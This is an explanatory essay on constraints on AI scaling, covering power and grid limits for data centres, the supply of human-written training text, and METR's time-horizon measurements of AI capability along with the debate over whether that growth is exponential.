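The longest delays come from connecting to the grid. Before a new power plant or data centre can connect, the grid operator must study how it will change the flow of power and whether lines need upgrading. Operators review projects in the order they applied, so valuable ones can wait behind less important ones. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* reports that the median power plant waited less than 20 months in 2005 and 55 months in 2023.

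Many developers therefore generate their own power on site, usually from gas. This requires turbines, which are also scarce. At the end of 2025, GE Vernova, one of the three largest manufacturers, already had orders into 2028. Small turbines derived from jet engines take 18 to 24 months from order to operation, while the larger and more efficient combined-cycle plants take 36 to 48. The analyst firm SemiAnalysis gives its forecast of new American power plants the heading "No Gas Until 2028". It also describes a compromise in Texas, where a new procedure called Batch Zero lets data centres combine their own generation with a grid connection.

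Local opposition is growing too, over air pollution, electricity prices and disruptions to the power supply. In Memphis, levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, rose sharply near the gas turbines that xAI had installed for Colossus. In the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states, wholesale electricity prices in the first quarter of 2026 were 76% higher than a year earlier. An independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres, though some in the industry blame the grid operator's forecasts. Power once flickered in homes from Washington to Chicago after a data centre disconnected from the regional grid, 404 Media reports. When a large user disconnects suddenly, the grid briefly has too much power, and its voltage and frequency can jump.

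The Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers America's lead in data centres fragile because grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition are becoming tighter constraints. It adds that American projects still move faster than those in most other countries.

Developers will abandon or shrink many of their plans. David Mytton, who writes about data centre energy, points out that an announced data centre is only a claim on power, land and political permission (Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*). Uptime Institute, which advises data centre operators, expects developers to build half of the proposed data centres above 100 megawatts, and half of those to reach their planned capacity (*Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels*, 2026). It concludes that the proposed data centres will use 25% of the planned power. This seems too low, because it leaves out the power used by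 data centres that open but fall short of their planned capacity. If those reached half their planned capacity on average, the share would be 37.5%.

Developers have nevertheless kept proposing new data centres, and Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counted 84 proposals above 100 megawatts in the first half of 2026. North America's share of the planned power fell from 80% in 2025 to 64% as developers looked elsewhere, according to Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026). Developers of the largest proposed sites still plan to run them entirely off the grid.

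### Power as a cost

Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025) argues that developers can overcome most of these obstacles by paying more for power. In the most advanced data centres, chips cost roughly ten times as much as power, so tripling the price of power would raise the combined cost of the two by about 18%. Epoch AI expects power shortages to delay projects by months, not years.

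Waiting for power is also expensive. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the chips and other hardware for a 9-gigawatt supercomputer would cost $200 billion, or about $22 billion per gigawatt. If this hardware lasts five years, it loses about $4.4 billion in value per gigawatt each year it sits idle. A developer with chips on order therefore has a strong reason to pay for less efficient turbines that arrive sooner.

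However, power may not stay so cheap compared with chips. In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI expected the infrastructure that powers the chips to cost about 40% as much as the chips themselves by 2030. If the price of that infrastructure then tripled, the combined cost would rise by 57%. Some projects would still be worth building, but the increase would matter to investors.

The larger question is whether enough power would be for sale. Epoch AI assumes that American AI data centres will need 100 gigawatts by 2030 and considers three possible sources.

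- **Gas.** GE Vernova and Siemens plan to make more than 200 gigawatts of turbines by 2030. American customers account for 20% to 40% of these companies' revenue, and planners count on only about 80% of a gas plant's capacity at peak times. If the same shares hold, that leaves 32 to 64 gigawatts for all American users.
- **Solar.** At the 2024 rate of 40 gigawatts a year, the United States would install 200 gigawatts of solar in five years. Because the sun doesn't always shine, Epoch AI divides this by five to get 40 gigawatts of data centre capacity. Off the grid, a one-gigawatt data centre would need about 150 square kilometres of panels, two and a half times the area of Manhattan, as well as batteries or gas for the night.
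- **Flexible demand.** Utilities build the grid for the few hours a year when demand peaks, so it has spare capacity the rest of the time. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, it could supply another 76 gigawatts if data centres cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, in partial reductions spread over about 85 hours. A cut of 1% would raise this to 126 gigawatts.

Gas and solar together total 72 to 104 gigawatts, but factories, homes and electric cars will need much of that. AI companies could outbid some of these buyers or persuade manufacturers to expand. Otherwise, the case for 100 gigawatts depends heavily on flexible demand, which nobody has tried near this scale. Google has agreed to reduce its power use at peak times in Indiana and Tennessee, but technology companies resisted a plan by PJM, the largest American grid operator, that could have forced data centres to accept interruptions.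 Epoch AI acknowledges that the 76-gigawatt estimate may be too optimistic.

Developers can also avoid the power limits of a single site by spreading a training run across several, as Google and OpenAI already do. Each site works on part of the data, and fast fibre links keep the sites' copies of the model synchronised. Epoch AI has outlined a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it expects developers to build sites of several gigawatts first, because distance makes training less efficient. Spreading out the work makes Pilz and colleagues' 9-gigawatt site unnecessary, but it doesn't reduce the total power AI needs.

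### A slowdown is likelier than a stop

The delays so far fit Epoch AI's prediction. In August 2025, EPRI listed a 1.2-gigawatt data centre that OpenAI planned for Abilene, Texas, by 2026. Only 0.3 gigawatts were operating in April 2026, but by November the site had 0.824 gigawatts of computing capacity, or about 1 to 1.15 gigawatts with cooling. The project was therefore at most slightly behind schedule. Equipment for on-site power is also selling fast. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, count 75 gigawatts of firm orders.

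Future projects may not be as quick as these. Developers use the best sites first, and new orders for turbines join a long queue. A company can pay to move up the queue, but the total power supply for AI can't grow faster than manufacturers and builders expand. The 404 Media article's claim that it is physically and economically impossible to build power fast enough is true if yearly doubling continues into the 2030s, but growth could still continue at a slower rate.

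Suppose that American AI data centres reach 100 gigawatts of capacity in 2030 and use 70 gigawatts on average. If the grid then grew by 3% a year and these data centres took the whole increase, they could add only 14 gigawatts of average use a year, so their power use would grow by 20% a year. Chips have become about 40% more efficient each year. If that continued, computing capacity could still grow by a factor of 1.2 × 1.4, or about 1.7, each year. It would double every 16 months, whereas the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled about every seven months since 2022.

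## The supply of human-written text for training

The stock of text on the public internet grows by only a few percent a year, while the amount developers use to train a leading language model has more than doubled each year. This resembles Modis's example of American oil, except that training on a text doesn't use it up. When the stock runs short, the amount of text available for each model therefore levels off instead of falling.

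### Why larger models need more text

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, so a lower loss is better. In 2022 researchers at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind fitted a formula to it, now known as the Chinchilla law:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

- *L* is the loss.
- *N* is the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.
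- *D* is the number of tokens in the training text.
- *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited *N* and *D*, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- *A*, *B*, α and β are constants that the researchers estimated from experiments.

If a developer enlarges only the model, the second term shrinks towards zero but the third stays the same. Since α and β are nearly equal, a developer gets the most out of a given amount of computing by increasing both in proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Training takes about 6*ND* operations, so the best amount of text for a training compute of *C* is

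*D* = √(20*C*/6)

Four times the compute calls for twice the text. DeepMind trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on four times as much text as its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion. The two used similar amounts of compute, and Chinchilla performed better (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*).

Epoch AI finds that language training sets have grown 3.7-fold a year. The largest published sets have grown more slowly, from about 370 billion words for GPT-3 in May 2020 to 36 trillion tokens, or about 29 trillion words at 0.8 words per token, for Alibaba's Qwen3 in April 2025. That is 2.4-fold a year. It is still slightly faster than the square-root rule implies, because developers often "overtrain", meaning they train a smaller model on more text than the rule recommends. The smaller model is cheaper to run for customers.

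### Estimating the stock

In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues forecast when training sets would grow as large as the supply of text. They estimated how much high-quality text existed in books, scientific papers and public code. These sources then made up 30% to 50% of training sets, so the team scaled up the total to include the other sources, mainly filtered web pages. This gave 9 trillion words, or about 11 trillion tokens, and their median forecast was that all of it would be in use by mid-2024. They expected lower-quality text to run out between 2030 and 2050.

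The forecast for high-quality text was wrong. In April 2024 Meta released Llama 3, which it had trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than the estimated stock. According to Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the paper's 2024 revision, two findings raised the estimate. The first, that carefully filtered web text trains models better than curated collections, raised it about fivefold. The second, that developers can train on the same text several times, raised it another two- to fivefold.

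The 2024 version therefore started from the entire indexed web, about 510 trillion tokens, with a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that 10% to 40% of this was usable and that repetition could multiply its value by at most five. For example, if 20% is usable and each token counts three times, the effective stock is 306 trillion tokens. They estimated the effective stock at about 300 trillion, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and expected a single training run to use all of it in 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032.

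The new stock was almost 30 times as large as the old estimate for high-quality text, yet the date moved by only four years.

### Three doublings left

Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens were 12% of the effective stock, so three more doublings would use up almost all of it. The stock is growing by about 7% a year, according to Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, quoted in Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*. If training sets keep growing 2.4-fold a year, the formula for a binding constraint gives

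years left = ln(300 ÷ 36) / (ln 2.4 − ln 1.07) ≈ 2.6

The table shows how the date changes with the size of the stock.

| Effective stock (trillion tokens) | Doublings left from Qwen3 | Date of full use |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5 | August 2026 |
| 300 | 3.1 | December 2027 |
| 900 | 4.6 | April 2029 |

Tripling the stock of human-written text would delay the December 2027 date by 16 months. The stock's annual growth has little effect on that date. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts this growth at only 3% a year, which would bring the date forward by about six weeks.

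Overtraining uses up the text sooner. Epoch AI calculated that the stock would last until 2027 if developers overtrained their largest models fivefold, and only until 2025 if they overtrained them 100-fold. Meta had overtrained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 tenfold.

Once the text runs out, developers can still make the model larger. By the Chinchilla law, this could improve the model as much as another 100-fold increase in compute would have with enough text. After that, the loss would level off, because the term *B*/*D*^β no longer shrinks.

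### Reading the same text again

Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models to find out how much repeated text is worth. One model with 8.7 billion parameters read 44 billion tokens four times. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of an identical model that had read 178 billion different tokens once. Their results fit the formula

*D*′ = *U* + 15*U*(1 − e^(−*R*/15))

- *U* is the number of different tokens.
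- *R* is the number of repeats after the first pass.
- *D*′ is the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful.

| Passes through the text | Value, as a multiple of one pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| Unlimited | 16 |

The estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes some repetition. Repeating the text up to the limit would multiply the estimate by another three to eight, which would delay running out by one and a half to two and a half years at current growth rates.

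Even this is too generous, because the formula leaves out the harm done by too many passes. The model starts to memorise its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else, a problem known as overfitting. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds a penalty for overfitting and finds that, beyond a threshold that depends on the data, a developer should spend extra computing on a larger model rather than on more passes.

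Computer code can fill part of the gap. In Muennighoff and colleagues' experiments, mixing Python code into the training set doubled the effective amount of text, even for tasks in ordinary language. But public code is also limited. For most languages other than English, text is already in short supply. After filtering, one large web collection has only about 100 million tokens of Basque or Slovenian.

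### Using more computing on the same text

Researchers have more recently studied how much a model could learn from a fixed amount of text with unlimited computing. Kim and colleagues used 200 million tokens. With the usual methods, a model with 1.4 billion parameters overfitted and did worse than one with 600 million. They corrected the overfitting with up to 30 times the usual weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training and so discourages memorising. They then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. The average beat any single model because each had learned somewhat different patterns.

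They estimated that the usual methods would need 5.17 times as much text to do as well. That figure is for the limit of infinitely many, infinitely large models, which nobody can train. But when they trained one small model to imitate a group of eight, it kept 83% of the group's advantage.

Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* that an earlier method for training on a fixed amount of data starts to give worse results once the amount of computing passes a certain point. They adjusted the weight decay and learning rate to the size of each run and averaged several models. With 100 million tokens of training data, this reduced perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token, by 14%, from about 28.5 to 24.5. A little over half of the gain came with the same amount of computing, and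 the rest took ten times as much.

If a fivefold saving held for the largest models, it would postpone the shortage by two years. But the effective stock is 3 million times larger than 100 million tokens, and nobody has published a test at anywhere near the scale of the full stock. These methods also make computing power scarce again, since each extra model in the group takes as much of it to train as the first.

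### Text written by models

AI models can produce text faster than people can. In early 2024 OpenAI's models reportedly generated 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. Paying people to write more text would be far less practical. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would write 70 trillion words in a year. They calculate that this would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and postpone the shortage of human-written text by about four months.

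A model trained on model-written text risks copying its errors and losing its variety. The computer scientist Nicolas Papernot, in Fortune (2024), compares this to photocopying a photocopy. Rare content disappears first. Suppose a fact appears in one of every million documents, and a model reproduces this frequency perfectly. If it writes a million documents, there is a 37% chance that none mentions the fact. If none does, a second model trained only on those documents cannot learn it, and each later generation loses other rare facts in the same way.

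Mixing human-written text back in reduces the problem because it keeps rare facts in the training set. Checking the output also helps. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go entirely by playing against itself, since the rules determine who has won, and DeepMind's AlphaGeometry learned from machine-generated geometry proofs. No such check exists for an essay or a legal opinion, so developers who rely on model-written text have few reliable ways to tell good output from bad.

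### Images, video and private messages

Models can also learn from images and video. Epoch AI counts one image, or one second of video, as about 30 tokens. In the 2022 version of their paper, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the internet held about 4.4 trillion images, or roughly 130 trillion tokens, a quarter of the text on the indexed web. Epoch AI thought that images, video and audio together might triple the data available for training. At current growth rates, tripling the data again adds 16 months. It is also unclear how much a model learns about law or medicine from video.

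Social media and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens that search engines can't reach. Adding both would roughly triple the raw stock of text, and Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this would delay the shortage by about a year and a half. Developers could use only part of this text, because most users never agreed to have their messages used for training and competing companies control the platforms.

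### Practice in place of text

Reinforcement learning reduces the need for text more than any of these. The developer gives the model a problem with a checkable answer, such as a sum or a program that must pass certain tests. In a common version, the model makes 16 attempts, software marks each one, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to write out a solution, so one problem can produce a lot of training material.

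The problems have to be the right difficulty, however. If all 16 attempts get the same mark, the model learns nothing because there is nothing to compare. This happens 85% of the time with a problem that the model solves in 99% of attempts, and 98% of the time with one that it solves once in a thousand attempts, but almost never with one that it solves half the time. As models improve, old problems become too easy and developers need harder ones.

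In *A Stargate for Data*, the AI researcher Will DePue writes that hard problems are already running out, just as public text is. Many of the early ones came free from the internet, but companies now pay experts to write new ones. He estimates that AI companies spend roughly $7 billion a year on outside data suppliers, and he expects them to spend more than $100 billion a year on data by 2030. If he is right, the scarce input is the time of experts who can write problems that the best models can't yet solve and specify how to mark the answers.

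Much of the information a model would need to do a whole job is also missing from the internet. DePue argues that models would be as good at accounting as they are at programming if developers had equally good accounting data. That is plausible, but programming is also easier to check, so data may not be the only reason models are better at it.

### Whether data has peaked

In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, told a large AI conference that pre-training as people knew it would "unquestionably end". He said that computing power was growing but data was not, "because we have but one internet" (Dastin 2024, *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*). He also said that the field had reached "peak data" and called data the fossil fuel of AI (Computing, *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former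 OpenAI chief scientist*). Elon Musk later claimed that AI had exhausted all human data (OpenMined, *No, AI hasn't run out of data*).

Sutskever's claim of "peak data" was premature if taken literally. Four months after the speech, Alibaba released Qwen3, trained on twice the 18 trillion tokens it had used for Qwen2.5 the previous September, though it had generated some of the new text with its own models. He was more accurate about where progress would come from. For GPT-5, OpenAI relied more on post-training, much of it reinforcement learning. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that Sutskever described the years from 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and those from 2026 as an age of research.

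Developers keep secret the numbers that determine whether text limits the largest models in 2026. Grok 4's training run used a hundredth of the compute at which Villalobos and colleagues expected text to run out. The compute trend implies a run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations in October 2026. Under the Chinchilla rule, that run would need 100 trillion tokens, a third of the effective stock. With tenfold overtraining, it would need 316 trillion, slightly more than the whole stock. Reinforcement learning would use some of the compute, which would lower both figures.

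Outside estimates of training set sizes are too rough to settle this. For GPT-4, Epoch AI lists 4.9 trillion words, or about 6 trillion tokens, while Villalobos and colleagues inferred 13 trillion tokens from its training compute. Epoch AI also lists 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, four times its figure for Qwen3. The gpt-oss-120b figure is close to what the model's training compute and size would imply, so it may include repeated text and tokens from reinforcement learning.

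Baron and colleagues write that AI is entering a "data-constrained regime", but their evidence is the forecast by Villalobos's team, which they date to 2026, the early end of its range. Spending is a more direct test of whether data is short. In 2024 Epoch AI observed that AI companies spent far more on computing than on data, and expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. It hasn't reversed. The $7 billion paid to outside data suppliers each year is about a seventh of OpenAI's computing budget for 2026 alone.

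This suggests that computing power still limits the largest models more than data does, although a shortage of hard problems and specialist knowledge to train on may already limit progress in some fields. The comparison is incomplete because the $7 billion leaves out what AI companies spend collecting data themselves, and some of their computing budget pays for writing and checking synthetic text.

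## Measured AI capability: the length of tasks that models can complete

The capability of AI models is harder to plot than the computing power, electricity and text that go into them, because most tests have a maximum score. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, avoids this problem by measuring how long each task would take a skilled person. The best model of March 2023 succeeded half the time on METR tasks that would take such a person about 4 minutes. By February 2026, the best model had the same success rate on tasks of about 12 hours. Researchers dispute whether this growth is exponential, whether its rate has begun to change, and how far it carries over to real jobs.

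### Why test scores can't keep doubling

Researchers can't extrapolate a long-term trend in AI capability from test scores, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. Scores can't exceed 100%, so a model that gets half the questions right can double its score only once. Models now reach the top of each new test so quickly that researchers keep replacing it with a harder one, and scores on the old and new tests aren't comparable.

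METR instead collects tasks that take people anywhere from one second to more than 20 hours, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. This is the model's 50% time horizon. It has no upper limit, as long as METR can find longer tasks. METR assumes that the chance of success falls with task length according to

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

- *p* is the chance that the model completes the task.
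- *t* is the time a skilled person needs for it.
- *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half.
- β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose β is 1, so that doubling a task's length halves the odds of success. The table shows how a model with a growing horizon would score on a test with only one-hour tasks.

| Time horizon | Score on one-hour tasks |
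|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 11% |
| 15 minutes | 20% |
| 30 minutes | 33% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 67% |
| 4 hours | 80% |
| 8 hours | 89% |

The horizon doubles at every step, but the test scores follow a logistic curve, so a score that flattens near 100% is not evidence that the horizon has stopped doubling.

### The tasks and the trend line

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks from three collections. The first has the shortest tasks, 66 small steps in software work that each take a person up to 30 seconds. The second, HCAST, has longer problems in programming, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. The third, RE-Bench, has open-ended machine learning research problems, each designed to take an expert about eight hours.

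METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If nobody has tried or completed a task, a researcher estimates its length. A model then attempts each task several times, software marks each attempt pass or fail, and METR finds the *h* and β that best match the results.

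METR fits a straight line to the logarithms of the leading models' horizons, and the slope gives the doubling time. For models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, the doubling time was about seven months.

### From four minutes to twelve hours

In January 2026 METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks and retested 14 models. The first four rows of the next table come from that release, METR (2026). The other rows include a later correction and come from METR's data file, as given in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

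| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3–13.6 hours |
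| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours |

From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 the horizon doubled 7.7 times, or once every four and a half months. The doubling time depends heavily on which models the fitted trend line includes.

| Models released since | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
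| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Doubling every 196 days means growing 3.6-fold a year, and doubling every 89 days means growing 17-fold. Growth has clearly sped up since 2024, but part of the difference comes from the change in tasks. On the enlarged task set, the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which makes the trend line steeper. METR didn't retest the models from before 2023, so the first row uses their old values in both columns.

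The blog post *METR Time Horizons* forecasts that the pace will drop again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending and can no longer grow as fast.

### Why the latest values are so uncertain

Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for just five of those. None takes longer than 30 hours. The strongest models complete most of the set, so METR has to estimate the task length at which they succeed half the time from near the edge of its data, where the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve.

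In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake of this kind in its software, a penalty that pulled β towards zero and so made every curve too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

METR then tried other reasonable methods, and some gave odd results. Counting every attempt by Opus 4.6 at tasks under 15 minutes as a success lowered the model's horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved its record. Under the formula, a model this strong should almost never fail a very short task. When it sometimes does, fitting those failures makes the whole curve shallower, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks.

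A few tasks can also change a model's measured horizon substantially. METR keeps most of its tasks private so that developers can't train on them. On the private tasks alone, Opus 4.6's horizon was 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference between this and its horizon on the full set came from the five public RE-Bench tasks, on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

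The human completion times add further uncertainty. About 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four of a task's true length, and the estimates for the longest tasks are probably too high. METR's rough adjustment for this lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by another 25% to 40%.

Such errors matter less for the trend than for any one model. Cutting a horizon by 40% removes about three-quarters of a doubling, or three months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

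In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, gives the model's time horizon as at least 16 hours.

METR then added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the results on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that some capabilities are still growing exponentially but that models are weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse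 than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### An S-curve that had already bent

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data fit a plateau as well as they fit exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

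That date implies a ceiling, because a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. On METR's original tasks, which the paper used, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes in July. The curve must therefore have passed through about 100 minutes in June, so its ceiling is about 200 minutes.

Seven weeks before the preprint appeared, METR had already published a horizon above the preprint's ceiling. It estimated 289 minutes for Opus 4.5 on the same tasks, although the 95% interval extended down to 110 minutes. Eleven days after the preprint, METR added Opus 4.6, whose corrected horizon of 12 hours is more than three times the ceiling. The enlarged task set may explain some of this difference. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% on the new tasks, but raising the ceiling by the same percentage would bring it to just over five hours, near the bottom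 of Opus 4.6's interval.

METR's original trend was no more accurate at that date. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour time horizon in February 2025, a doubling every 196 days gives 3.4 hours in February 2026. Neither curve predicted the speed-up, but the exponential could still catch up with the measurements later, while the S-curve had almost no growth left.

### Errors in minutes and errors in logarithms

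Ge and colleagues also compared how closely the curves fit the past data. The mean squared error was 27 for their S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential. With horizons measured in minutes, these values correspond to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes.

The comparison favours the S-curve because the two curves were fitted differently. Ge and colleagues minimised errors in minutes, while METR worked with logarithms and so minimised proportional errors. This table uses two hypothetical errors to show how much that difference matters.

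| Error | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in natural logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| A 173-minute horizon, overestimated by 20% | 1,197 | 0.03 |
| A 5.4-minute horizon, underestimated tenfold | 24 | 5.3 |

Measured in minutes, the first error counts 50 times as much as the second, but measured in logarithms it counts only 1/160 as much. An S-curve fitted in minutes can therefore be badly wrong about every model before 2024 and still appear to fit very well. It also has three adjustable parameters, while METR's curve has two, which helps it match the data it was fitted to. Ge and colleagues acknowledge both problems and call the comparison unfair. The S-curve also failed a better test, which was to predict the results of models released after it was fitted.

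### Base ability times reasoning

Their second model is harder to dismiss because it includes a mechanism. It treats a model's horizon as a product:

*h* = γ₁ × *b* × (1 + γ₂ × *r*)

- *b* is base ability, which comes from larger models and better training data.
- *r* is reasoning ability, which counts only for models trained to work through problems at length, starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024.
- γ₁ and γ₂ are constants estimated from the data.

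Both abilities follow S-curves. When quantities multiply, their growth rates add, so total growth can look exponential while one factor levels off and the other starts to grow quickly. Ge and colleagues prove this for a simplified product of several S-curves. Growth starts exponential, slows each time a factor passes its inflection point, and ends after the last factor has done so.

They estimate that base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. The projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens, so results from early 2026 models don't count against it. However, METR's report of continued exponential gains in November 2026 is evidence against the projection, at least for tasks that software can check.

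Kurzweil also describes progress as a series of S-curves, but he is confident that the next one will arrive. Ge and colleagues leave open whether researchers will find another advance as large as reasoning, and the data can't settle that question. Two factors may also be too few, since developers improved their data, training methods and model designs during these years as well.

On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander puts the paper by Ge and colleagues first in a list of cases where forecasters wrongly expected a trend to bend. He argues that people who think AI will stop short of some level should either model what drives its progress, including data centres and better algorithms, or explain why they expect that progress to end sooner than Lindy's law suggests. The criticism fits the first S-curve well but is less fair to the second model, which proposes a cause, though without any data on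 compute or algorithms. Ge and colleagues had also called continued exponential growth plausible and said they wanted to show how fragile forecasts of it were.

The version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) has a bolder title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract still places the inflection point in the past and disclaims any rigorous forecast, and it adds a call for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts. The call is reasonable, but the title claims more than the analysis can support, because when several curves fit the same past data, a researcher can't conclude from the fit that one of them is false.

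### Four curves through the same data

The blog post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyses METR's results with a method from educational testing, which gives each model an ability score and each task its own difficulty. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a human needs, but two tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. The post then fits four curves to the growth of ability over time. One is a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth in the length of tasks that models can complete, with a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1).

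All four shapes predict held-out results about equally well. For each shape, the table gives the mean predicted date at which models reach a 50% chance of completing very long tasks, with 95% intervals.

| Growth of ability | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028–May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031–October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027–January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028–January 2033) |
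| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027–October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028–March 2032) |
| Levels off | almost never | almost never |

The 125-year mark comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that uses it as the threshold for a system that can automate coding. The dates projected by the three curves that keep growing differ by ten months for one-month tasks and by more than two and a half years for 125-year tasks. The uncertainty is larger than this spread because the post treats its figures for how long the tasks take people as exact.

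A METR researcher replied that the results going back to 2019 would best fit a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law. After the older models were added to the post's analysis, the four shapes still fit about equally well. None of them captures the visible kink in 2024, when growth sped up. The power law could have shown either acceleration or slowdown, and the best fit was accelerating, so the analysis shows no sign of a slowdown, though it can't rule one out.

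### Points on one scale, doublings on another

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The leading score was 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 142 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Growth since September 2024 has been linear, at a rate Epoch AI puts at about 14 points a year.

The two measures are nevertheless consistent. Among the models METR tested, about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success, according to Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Then

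*h* ∝ 2^(ECI/5)

and 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings, or sevenfold growth with a doubling time of 4.3 months. A steady gain on the ECI is an exponential gain in hours. Whether AI progress is linear or exponential therefore depends on the scale, and neither scale measures how useful the models are.

On METR's scale, a tenfold increase in task length doesn't always mean the same increase in difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses a flexible curve to convert the time a task takes humans into its difficulty for AI. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

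This could explain part of the speed-up in 2024, when models crossed the easy stretch. The horizon rose from 3.6 minutes to an hour between the GPT-4 version of November 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doubling every 3.9 months. But growth didn't slow on the harder stretch. The horizon doubled every 3.2 months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, or every 4.0 months with Opus 4.6's lower value from the private tasks.

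Either scale can still show a change in pace. Epoch AI found that the ECI rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's own capability index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Yearly gains in points are not shrinking, though they should be if a plateau were near.

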